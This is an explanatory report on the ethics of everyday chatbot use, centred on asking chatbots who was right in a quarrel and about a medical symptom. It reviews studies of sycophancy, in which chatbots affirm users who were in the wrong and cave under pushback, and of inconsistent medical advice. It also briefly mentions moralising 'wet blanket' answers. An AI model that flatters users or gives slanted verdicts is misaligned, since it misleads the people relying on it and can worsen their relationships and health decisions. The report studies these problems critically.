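# The Ethics of Using AI Systems in Daily Life

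## What the question is and the ideas needed to answer it

The ethics of using AI systems in daily life concerns how people ought to use chatbots and similar programs in their private affairs. It covers when to follow the advice these programs give, which tasks to hand over to them, what to tell them, and what users owe to other people affected by the conversation. A chatbot is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in 2022. Much of the older writing on AI and ethics deals with institutions, such as a bank that scores loan applicants by algorithm or an army that buys autonomous weapons. This report deals mainly with the decisions of ordinary users, but also with the duties developers and legislators have towards them.

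A woman with a job and a teenage son might use AI systems many times in one day. Before breakfast she tells a chatbot her side of a quarrel with her sister and asks who was right. She also tells it that one of her legs has been swollen since Sunday. It suggests waiting a few days, and she has to decide whether to do that or ring the doctor. Her son wants the chatbot's help with a history essay, though he and his teacher might not agree on what counts as help. At lunch she lets an assistant choose her next phone contract. She has it draft a note to a colleague whose father has died, finds the draft better than anything she would have written, and hesitates over whether to send it. A personal agent, meaning an AI system that acts through its user's own accounts, could clear her inbox if she gave it access. Late in the evening she tells the chatbot things about her marriage that her husband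 would not want anyone to hear. When it misunderstands her, she snaps at it and then wonders whether that matters.

She may well be wrong to trust the chatbot about the leg and right to trust it about the phone contract, even though the same program answers both questions in the same confident tone. The condolence note raises no question of accuracy, and the conversation about her marriage involves someone who is not there to object.

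### How many people use these systems, and for what

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users, as BNN Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, and in September it put the number at 1.2 billion a week. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains why the second figure may be too high. According to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI identified signed-in users by their login and everyone else by their browser cookies. A person with two accounts could therefore count twice, as could someone who visited from a phone and a laptop without signing in. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way, and there is no reliable public estimate of the number of distinct people. Other companies' chatbots also have users, however, so "about a billion people"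 is a fair description of the scale.

The evidence for the United States is better because it comes from surveys, which count people rather than logins. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and roughly a quarter used them daily. The most common purpose was looking for information, which 42% of all adults did (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*), while 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work. A fifth of adults sought medical advice from them, Good Morning America reported from the same survey. One in ten used them for emotional support, and the share was twice as high among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. The Next Web reported that only 4% turned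 to chatbots for companionship, which is still around ten million people.

OpenAI's own records show a similar pattern. Chatterji and colleagues sorted ChatGPT conversations by topic in 2025 and found that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. Tutoring accounted for about a tenth of messages, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) found that the same three topics still led a year later. People were more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something, such as code or an edited text. Outside work, the largest category was asking, which OpenAI defines as seeking information or clarification. Health care takes up more than 5% of all messages, according to Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for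 health questions* (2026), and Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations happen outside clinic hours.

People also seem to ask more of chatbots as they get used to them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that a sample of users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure is weaker evidence because it is a running total and cannot fall. The rise in daily messages suggests that using a chatbot becomes a habit for many people, and a habit is harder to examine than a single decision.

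Half of American adults do not use chatbots. Six in ten of these non-users told Gottfried and colleagues that a lack of interest was a major reason, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next.

### Why a chatbot answers as it does

A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from examples to produce text. Developers build the model in stages, two of which matter for what follows.

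In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous quantity of writing, much of it from the internet. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual continuation more probable. Billions of repetitions produce a program that can plausibly continue almost any text, such as a recipe, a legal letter or a doctor's reply to a worried patient. Plausible continuations are often true because much of what people write is true, but the procedure does not check for truth directly. The writing also records how people treat one another. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) observe in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that a system trained on such writing will pick up the expectations attached to particular roles and could exploit them.

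After this stage, a model does not reliably answer questions and may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on human ratings. Usually, people read two answers to the same message and mark the better one. The developers then train a second model to predict these choices, so that it can score any answer, and adjust the chatbot until its answers score highly. The score measures whether people would prefer the answer. This mostly benefits the user, since people prefer answers that are clear and correct. But when the rater cannot tell whether an answer is correct, or when the correct answer is unwelcome, the training can reward an answer for being agreeable even if it does not help the user. The result is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the facts warrant.

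Developers have since added other methods. They train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as sums or code that either runs or fails, and they write principles for judging answers. These methods help most when there is something to check. Nobody has a correct answer to check against for the quarrel between the two sisters, and both the chatbot and a rater who reads the conversation see only what one sister wrote about it.

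### Relying on advice and trusting it

A user relies appropriately on an AI when she follows its advice where it is right and rejects it where it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, a 2025 review, traces this distinction to Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation and regarded both as failures. People may underrely on AI because, for example, they overrate their own ability or remember its last mistake.

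Researchers disagree about how strict the definition of appropriate reliance should be. *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024) counts reliance as adequate whenever a person accepts a correct answer or rejects an incorrect one. By that standard, someone who accepts everything from an accurate assistant relies on it adequately nearly every time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also requires that the user be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything fails this second requirement, because he is merely complying and the good results are due to the system.

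I think most people would say on reflection that the stricter standard is better for ethics, but it has a drawback that its advocates tend to overlook.

Suppose an assistant answers 95 of 100 questions correctly. A man who accepts every answer also gets 95 right. His more critical neighbour overrides ten answers. She corrects four of the five errors but replaces six right answers with wrong ones, so she gets 93. Overriding improves accuracy only when it corrects more errors than it adds, and a more accurate assistant leaves fewer errors to correct. But some errors do more harm than others. If one of the errors she corrected was about a swollen leg caused by a blood clot, the man's two extra correct answers hardly make up for accepting it.

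Another difficulty is that people mostly ask because they do not know the answer. The woman cannot compare the chatbot's opinion of her leg with the right one. She has to judge it indirectly, by whether she gave it the facts a doctor would want and how bad a wrong answer would be.

Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable because one expects good things of another, whereas reliance is what a person does. The two often go together, but a tired student may copy an answer he doubts, and a careful student may check an answer she fully expects to be right. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar pattern among Americans under 30, who use AI more than older Americans but are also more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves. The illustration is imperfect, because expecting harm from a technology is not quite the same as distrusting its advice. A survey of how much people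 trust chatbots therefore cannot establish how much they rely on them. Overreliance is also typically unintentional, so resolving to be sceptical does little to prevent it.

### Handing over a task

The condolence note shows that accuracy is not the only thing that matters. In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher describes the personal use of AI as cognitive outsourcing, or giving a mental task to a person or machine instead of doing it oneself.

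People outsourced tasks long before computers. Danaher, for example, has an accountant do his tax return. Outsourcing to a person raises questions about the helper, who should agree to the work and be paid fairly for it. It also raises questions about the task, because some tasks seem to require the person's own involvement. Danaher borrows Michael Sandel's example of a best man who has someone else write his speech, which seems disrespectful however good the speech is. Using a program instead of a hired writer removes the concern about fair pay, but not the concern about disrespect.

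Danaher adds an idea from the psychology of tools, that a tool can change a person's task as well as her result. A person with pen and paper can do harder sums than a person without them by writing the figures in columns and applying a simple procedure instead of holding the figures in her head. Danaher concludes that one should look at a person's whole "cognitive ecology", the surroundings and tools with which she thinks, and ask how a new tool changes the rest of it. In the case of the condolence note, the task changes from finding words to judging whether somebody else's words will do.

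Danaher argues that worries of this sort can't be dismissed by comparing them to old worries about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that writing will weaken people's memories and give them only the appearance of wisdom. That complaint now looks quaint, and a common reply is that complaints about AI will too. Danaher objects that writing and AI assistants may not affect thinking in the same way, so each complaint has to be examined in detail. He adds that Socrates looks wrong only in hindsight, which nobody yet has about AI.

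Danaher then examines three objections. The first, often called deskilling, is that people lose abilities when machines exercise them instead. The second is that people lose autonomy, which here means choosing for reasons one understands, among adequate options, free of coercion and manipulation. The third is that leaving personal messages to an assistant damages relationships. Danaher thinks each objection has some merit but none is decisive. On his account, the most important consideration is where the value of a task lies. Friends who let a phone divide a restaurant bill lose nothing, because they only wanted the right amount. But if the value lies in doing the task oneself, or in doing it attentively, that value is lost when an assistant does it instead. It also matters how likely the user is to be without the assistant at some point, and how badly she would then manage.

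This test leaves a good deal to judgment. Many tasks are valuable in both ways, and for Danaher, which value comes first depends on the individual's priorities and society's norms. A student and a teacher, for example, may disagree about what an essay is for. They can use the test to identify that disagreement, but the test alone cannot settle it. Danaher had in mind the assistants of 2018, such as Siri and Cortana, which mainly searched, scheduled and suggested. His question about a task's purpose is still useful because it does not depend on how capable the assistant is.

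The idea of outsourcing fits some uses badly, though. When the woman talks to the chatbot about her marriage late at night, she is turning to it as she might turn to a friend, not giving it a job she would otherwise have done herself.

### Filling a role

Earp and colleagues begin with a user who tells a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed, does not know what to do and has no one to talk to. The chatbot replies that it cannot discuss his personal life, changes the subject and recommends that he look elsewhere for support. If the chatbot were a mental health app, this reply would seem a serious fault, perhaps a programming error. If it were a maths tutor, the reply might seem a sensible limit, and the user might even feel embarrassed at having gone to the wrong place. The words are the same in both cases, so the difference in how we judge them must come from the chatbot's role.

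The example is persuasive about roles in general but slightly less so about the tutor. We would not expect a human maths tutor who heard this from a pupil to provide therapy, but most people would think badly of one who simply returned to the algebra. Some duties to a person in distress seem to hold in nearly every role, and roles differ in how much more they require.

Expectations that vary in this way are relational norms. The model that Earp and colleagues use explains them by four functions that relationships can serve:

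- Care means giving help in response to need, without expecting a particular return.
- Transaction means exchanging benefits fairly, with each side keeping track of what it gives and gets.
- Hierarchy means coordinating people with unequal authority, to the benefit of both.
- Mating covers finding and keeping a sexual partner, and potentially raising children.

Each kind of relationship calls for some of these functions and rules out others, to varying degrees. Parents owe young children care and have authority over them. Close friends owe each other care and usually don't keep track of favors. Employers and employees are related by transaction and hierarchy, which is why a sexual remark that a spouse might welcome is objectionable from a boss. In earlier work with a US sample, Earp and co-workers measured which functions people expected of each relationship. These expectations predicted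 moral judgments about behavior in the relationships better than genetic relatedness or social closeness did.

That result concerns relationships between humans, and the model describes what people expect without showing that they are right to expect it. Expectations also vary between places and over time. Neighbours may help each other freely in a farming village but keep their distance in a city block, and patients now expect a share in decisions that doctors once made for them. Earp and colleagues therefore leave open how far the norms apply to machines. They assume that present systems have no feelings or welfare, so a chatbot acting as a friend cannot need anything from its user in the way a friend does. It can still behave as if it did, and some users will respond to those apparent needs, whether they believe in them or are playing along. Unlike a human friend, it does not get tired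 and is available at any hour.

The model is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. A maths tutor has a role before the conversation starts, but ChatGPT may act as a tutor, then a travel agent, then a confidant within one conversation, without anyone announcing the change. The user may then apply the expectations of one role to advice given in another. Users as well as designers can benefit from asking which role the chatbot is filling at the moment and whether it can do what that role requires.

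In almost all these roles, a user who enters into a relationship with a chatbot also enters into one with the company that provides it. Earp and colleagues call such relationships layered. Similarly, a patient who sees a doctor may also be dealing with an insurer, whose interests differ from those of both patient and doctor. A child's relationship with a nanny depends on a contract between the nanny and the parents. But parents who have to let a nanny go will normally care how the child takes it, and the nanny may care too. A company has no such built-in concern for the user. It has an interest in continued use, and it can change the chatbot's manner, raise the price or close the service. When the makers of Replika, a companion chatbot, changed it so that it no longer returned sexual advances, some users reported distress.

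The company's interests and the user's can coincide, but the conversation gives the user little sign of when they diverge. A chatbot that presents itself as a friend appears to offer care, but it runs as part of a commercial transaction. Constant reminders of this might spoil the comfort that a lonely person gets from the chatbot, but without them the person might confide more than is wise. Earp and colleagues see this as a dilemma and do not claim to resolve it.

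Some users can avoid part of the problem by running a model on their own computer, where no provider collects their conversations or changes the model. They still depend on choices its developers made in training, including which answers to reward.

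## Asking a chatbot who was right in a quarrel

The woman who asked about her sister had promised to look after her sister's children and cancelled the same morning. She tells the chatbot that she had slept badly all week, that her sister never asks how she is, and that the phone call ended in shouting. The chatbot answers that she was right to protect her limits and that her sister's anger is not her responsibility. She feels better. She has not mentioned that this was her third cancellation since the summer, or that her sister lost a day's pay. She had forgotten the earlier cancellations, and nobody had told her about the pay.

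Part of the trouble is that the chatbot has only her account. An honest stranger who read only that might well take her side too, though a careful one would add that hearing one side of a quarrel is not enough to judge it. Training on human ratings pushes the answer further in the same direction, since nobody rates it on the sister's behalf. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to the journal *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of such training.

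OpenAI ran into the problem in 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then one of its most popular models. According to the company's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, its standard tests looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

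Flattery of this kind is also hard to recognise because it rarely sounds like flattery. Stanford (2026) describes a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed, and who asked a model whether that was wrong. The model called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a "genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

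Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, including GPT-4o. Newer models have since overtaken all 11. The study looked for affirmation of the user's conduct, whereas earlier researchers had mostly counted how often a model agreed with a false statement. A model can affirm what someone did while disagreeing with what they say, as when a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you".

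The researchers gave the models 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts (such as forging a former supervisor's signature), and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. People on that forum describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and other members vote. Cheng and colleagues used only posts in which members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models affirmed the poster in 51% of these cases and affirmed 47% of the potentially harmful acts.

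On the ordinary requests for advice, the models affirmed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The study's headline figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", seems to be an average of the gaps in percentage points across the three collections. It is easy to misread as a ratio, which would put the models at 58% on these requests.

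These rates cover only answers that took a clear position. For a typical model, the rate for ordinary advice is based on 885 of the 3,027 requests, so a user may often get no verdict. In the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the pattern held when they also counted implicit approval.

### What the affirmation does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes adapted from the forum, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to endorse them or to disapprove. The endorsing version sided with users about as often as commercial chatbots did.

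After these live conversations, people the chatbot had endorsed felt 25% more in the right than those it had criticised, or about one point on a seven-point scale. They were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, or about half a point. The effects were larger in the experiments with imagined disputes, where endorsed participants felt 43% and 62% more in the right. Participants in those experiments also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had read criticism.

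A warm, chatty reply influenced these judgments as much as a neutral, machine-like one. Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed human more but were swayed just as much by the AI. Many described the chatbot that sided with them as "fair" or "objective", and in the experiment that measured this, the judgments of those who thought their adviser more objective shifted more. The woman asking about her sister faces this risk because she went to the chatbot for an impartial opinion.

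Every participant got either flattery or criticism, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from each. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral reply but found that people often took it as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having the model generate an answer and then remove any validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Both results can be true, because people can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more. But they suggest that the criticism may account for part of what Cheng and colleagues found.

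Another difficulty with the live conversations is that nobody knew who had been at fault. The researchers had asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, and the critical chatbot disapproved regardless of the facts. Some of the people who became readier to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot's stance influences people, but much weaker evidence that its endorsement left participants with a less accurate view of their conflict.

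Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with the sycophantic version ended up less satisfied with their real social contacts than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. The effect is small, and the study used topics where uncritical support was likely to do harm, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help. Still, the effect appeared after only 12 conversations, and many users have had far more.

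### Whether Reddit voters are the right standard

Meng's letter also questions the comparison with humans. Simanaitis (2026) reports in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* that Meng argues highly rated online comments may not reflect how people talk to each other in real life, where they flatter too. This is a fair point, because a friend who heard over coffee about the cancelled morning would probably be kinder than a few hundred strangers.

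In the same issue, Cheng and colleagues replied to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that the right comparison depends on the chatbot's role. They had compared the models with people who had no stake in the conflict because users often regard chatbots as neutral outsiders. Their findings also held when they used the judgments of paid online workers in place of Reddit votes. Whether close friends would differ more or less from the models remains an open question. The reply fits Earp and colleagues' account of relational norms, in which a comforter and a judge owe the user different things. A harsh forum would be the wrong standard if the woman had wanted comfort, but she asked who was right.

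The 51% figure does not by itself establish that the models leaned towards the user, because someone who tossed a coin for each case would also side with about half of the posters. The exchange of letters did not bring out this weakness. The figure does show that the models often disagreed with the voters. The evidence for a lean comes from the ordinary requests for advice, where humans and models answered the same questions and the models were far more approving.

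The Reddit comparison is better in one respect than its critics acknowledge, because the voters, like the models, had only the poster's side of the story. The voters still found the poster at fault, so a one-sided account can't be the whole explanation for the models' leniency.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) describes a different test, which needs no human verdicts. Researchers write an account of a conflict from each side, ask the model about each version separately, and count how often it clears both people. Clearing both is correct when neither did anything wrong. But a model that does so regularly is responding to who is telling the story, so a user learns little about the quarrel from its verdict.

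### Whether people act on the advice

A flattering verdict matters partly because people often follow a chatbot's advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most of them talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions about their hobbies.

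People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. More than 60% said they had followed the advice even when it had serious consequences. Overall sycophancy did not predict who followed the advice, but an exploratory analysis found that people followed it more often after conversations with more flattery. This link may not be causal, because people who draw more flattery from a chatbot may already be more inclined to follow advice.

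Following the advice was not necessarily a mistake. Luettgau and colleagues found potentially harmful content in only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages, and a filter removed it before anyone read it. Much of the rest may have been sensible. Participants reported their own behaviour, so some may have said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear. Even so, the trial makes it hard to believe that people treat such conversations as idle talk.

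The benefit was harder to find. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, and the groups did not differ at the follow-up. That comparison is demanding, because talking about a hobby is usually more pleasant than talking about a quarrel. It also measures general well-being, and a person's score may not rise even if she settles a dispute with her sister.

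### What newer models do

GPT-4o is now an old model, and at least one developer has worked on the problem since. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which users asked the company's chatbot, Claude, what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. In the relationship conversations, one common pattern was that Claude agreed outright that the absent person was in the wrong.

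This 25% and the 51% reported by Cheng and colleagues come from different kinds of samples, so the gap does not show that the problem has halved. Cheng and colleagues used only Reddit posts in which voters had found the user at fault. Anthropic did not select conversations by who was at fault, so its sample included many in which the user had presumably behaved well and agreeing with them would not have been flattery.

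Anthropic also found that users argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, in 21% of conversations against an average of 15%. Claude was sycophantic 18% of the time when users pushed back, compared with 9% when they did not. The company then wrote artificial conversations containing this sort of pressure and trained its next models on them. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

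That comparison comes from a deliberately hard test, in which the new model had to continue real conversations where an earlier model had already been sycophantic, so it does not show that the rate in ordinary use fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, used another of its models as the grader, and acknowledges that it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training material. But the result shows that one developer did curb a trait that users like, which counts against the more pessimistic reading of Cheng and colleagues' argument that developers have little incentive to do so.

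Reducing flattery can have drawbacks. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" (discouraging or moralising) answers. If a user's partner blames her for everything, a chatbot that looks for her share of the fault could do her more harm than one that flatters her.

Other recent models still often flatter users. In a November 2026 paper, Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. Without special instructions, it agreed 71.7% of the time with opinions that users had stated on contested research questions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to a factual question, its accuracy was 59.6%. A larger model might do better, and neither measure concerns quarrels. But chatbot users at the end of 2026 have no good reason to assume that the problem is gone, or that it is equally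 bad in every product.

### Reasons for asking anyway

The woman could ring a friend instead, though a friend may not be available before breakfast. Some users in Anthropic's sample said they came to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional, but for a quarrel between sisters the usual alternative is a friend or relative. A cousin who hears about the shouting will have to take a side or refuse to, and may remember it long after the sisters have made up. A chatbot will not repeat the story to the family, although the company behind it may keep a record.

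The advice may also be good. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 to 50 posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline with the most popular human replies. The raters were teachers, counsellors, fitness coaches and others who give advice in their work, and they did not know who had written each answer. They preferred both models to the best human replies, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5, but the raters liked it better and it scored higher on every other quality.

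This counts in favour of chatbots, but it does not carry over well to quarrels. A man who can't get out of bed in the morning knows most of the relevant facts about his problem, and nobody disputes his account. The raters also judged how the advice read and did not see what happened to anyone who took it. The study gives the woman some reason to ask a chatbot how she might open a difficult conversation with her sister, but almost no reason to ask it who was right.

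She may want sympathy more than a ruling, which is fine. Meng warns that reducing sycophancy could make chatbots seem less empathetic, and a person who has just been shouted at may need to calm down before she can think about anyone else. But it becomes a problem if she treats the sympathy as a judgment against her sister, who hasn't been able to give her side.

### Rules a user could follow

The most obvious rule is to remember that chatbots flatter, but a study of a similar warning does not support relying on it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. They trusted it a little less than people who saw no banner did, but the researchers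 found no reliable change in how right they felt or how willing they were to make repairs, though the results leave room for a small benefit. A banner stating only that the chatbot was an AI, the kind of disclosure some legislators favour, had no detectable effect on any outcome measured.

Telling the chatbot to be objective works better at changing how it responds. Naveed and Fain instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. Agreement with users' opinions fell from 71.7% to 54.8%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 59.6% to 81.9%. In experiments where about 400 people discussed policy or wrote emails, participants found this version less respectful and less satisfying than the default. A user who gives this instruction will therefore probably enjoy the conversation less. Any praise the chatbot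 still gives also calls for caution, because people who think their adviser is objective seem to be more easily swayed.

Asking for the other person's side is a sensible rule, but the evidence for it is only indirect. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers mentioned the other person's perspective less often, which may be partly why they make users less willing to apologise. In their paper on warning labels, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models could offer several perspectives or ask questions before giving a view, but they did not test either idea. Even when asked for the other side, no chatbot can supply facts it hasn't been told. It can guess that the sister felt let down, but it won't know about the lost day's pay.

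The user can also try the researchers' two-sided test by opening a new conversation, telling the story as her sister would, and asking the same question. If the chatbot's answer now favors the sister, its first answer depended on who was telling the story. No study has tried this with ordinary users. Having to write her sister's version may do the user some good even if the second answer is useless.

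When a chatbot tends to flatter users, its criticism deserves more attention than its praise. Suppose it affirms 51% of users who were in the wrong, as in the Reddit posts, and 90% of those who were in the right, a figure chosen for illustration. If a user starts with a 50% chance of having been right, that chance rises to about 64% when the chatbot takes her side, whereas the chance that she was at fault rises to about 83% when it criticises her. The difference is smaller with a model that criticises everyone, such as one prone to "wet blanket" answers.

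For the same reason, she should be wary of arguing until the verdict changes. Anthropic's figures don't prove that pushing back causes sycophancy, and sometimes the user is correcting a real misunderstanding. But if the chatbot changes its verdict when she has only repeated that she disagrees, without adding a fact, the earlier answer is probably the better guide.

None of these rules replaces talking to the sister, and talking to the chatbot may make the user less likely to do so. In another of their experiments, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues asked 592 people to discuss a personal situation with a chatbot and then imagine raising it with someone close to them. After talking to the sycophantic version, people were more inclined to feel that they had already talked it through enough, and they expected to need more effort to make the other person understand. Both effects were small, and the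 imagined listener was a confidant, not an opponent in a quarrel. Still, if a user no longer feels any need to ring her sister, that doesn't mean the matter is settled.

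## Asking a chatbot about a symptom

Unlike the quarrel, the swollen leg raises a question of fact. Either the woman has a blood clot or the swelling has some other cause, and a scan would normally show which. The chatbot, which was trained on far more medical writing than she will ever read, suggested waiting a few days. Waiting would mean relying on a program that has never seen her leg, but if she rings the doctor, she rejects the advice of a program that would easily outscore her in a medical exam.

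### Counting good and bad reliance

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures that have since become common. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Only questions where her first answer differed from the AI's count, because her final answer can't show reliance if they already agreed. The first measure is the percentage of questions on which she switched to the AI's answer, out of those she initially got wrong and the AI got right. The second is the percentage on which she kept her own answer, out of those she initially got right and the AI got wrong. Someone who always accepts the AI's advice scores 100% on the first and zero on the second.

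Her first answer matters because without it nobody can tell whether the AI talked her into a mistake or she would have made it anyway. Schemmer and colleagues think this makes a major ethical difference.

Suppose a person is right on 60 of 100 medical questions and an AI on 80, and their answers overlap as follows.

| Her first answer | The AI's answer | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 52 |
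| Wrong | Right | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12 |

If she always follows the AI, she gets 80. If she could tell perfectly when to follow it, she would accept all 28 corrections, resist all 8 errors, and get 88. If she accepts 21 of the corrections and resists 2 of the errors, she gets 52 + 21 + 2 = 75, which is 15 more than she would get alone but 5 fewer than if she always followed the AI.

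Because she turned down seven corrections, she would have to catch all eight errors to beat always following the AI, and even then she would get only 81. The odds are against her because the AI offers her 28 corrections and makes only 8 errors.

Real people can do much worse than this. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation accepted 30% of its corrections and resisted 72% of its errors. At those rates, the person in the example would get about 66. The participants had some reason to be cautious, though. The AI normally judged 86% of reviews correctly, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time and didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

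### What happened when the public asked chatbots

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a scenario about a health problem that might come up at home, such as a sudden severe headache. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions. Three groups consulted chatbots that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

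When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ reliably on the course of action, and all of them tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

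The woman most needs to know whether to ring the doctor, but the gap between 94.9% and 34.5%, which has attracted most of the attention, concerns naming conditions. Even by themselves, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and people using them did so at most 44.2% of the time. The scoring may also widen the gap in naming conditions, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

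Still, Bean and colleagues found that a good deal of information was clearly lost in the conversations. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their rate when given the full text. Often they had too little information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary details, and the person added symptoms later in only seven of those. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the chatbot towards the explanation they already had in mind.

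The second loss was larger. Many people left a relevant condition out of their answer even though the chatbot had mentioned it. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation. Of these, 34% were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions people named in their answers, so people chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. This is the same weakness as in the worked example. But the two measures can't be calculated from the trial because nobody gave an answer before consulting the chatbot. For the same reason, the trial doesn't show how many people gave up a correct idea because of a chatbot.

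The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One chatbot recommended emergency care, and the other advised lying down in a dark room. A person at home sees only one of these answers. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

One possible reason people with a search engine did at least as well is that a good web page on headaches lists the warning signs whether or not the reader has thought of them, while a chatbot tends to respond to what the user has typed.

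The problem could be worse for real patients. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a 2026 paper on patients' use of chatbots, points out that test cases are already written out. The participants in the trial could have copied out the scenario, but the woman has to work out for herself which of her sensations and recent activities are worth mentioning. Doctors help by taking a history. In a classic study cited in the paper, the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the history matched the one doctors finally accepted for 66 of 80 new outpatients. But the woman can press on her leg and answer follow-up questions that no written scenario covers, and she has more at stake than the participants, who received £2.25 each.

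It is not known which of these matters more. *Symptom checkers* (Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues, 2026) argues that written scenarios cannot establish how accurate such tools are when people use them at home. Researchers would have to recruit people before they have symptoms, then have them record their symptoms and the care they use as these occur.

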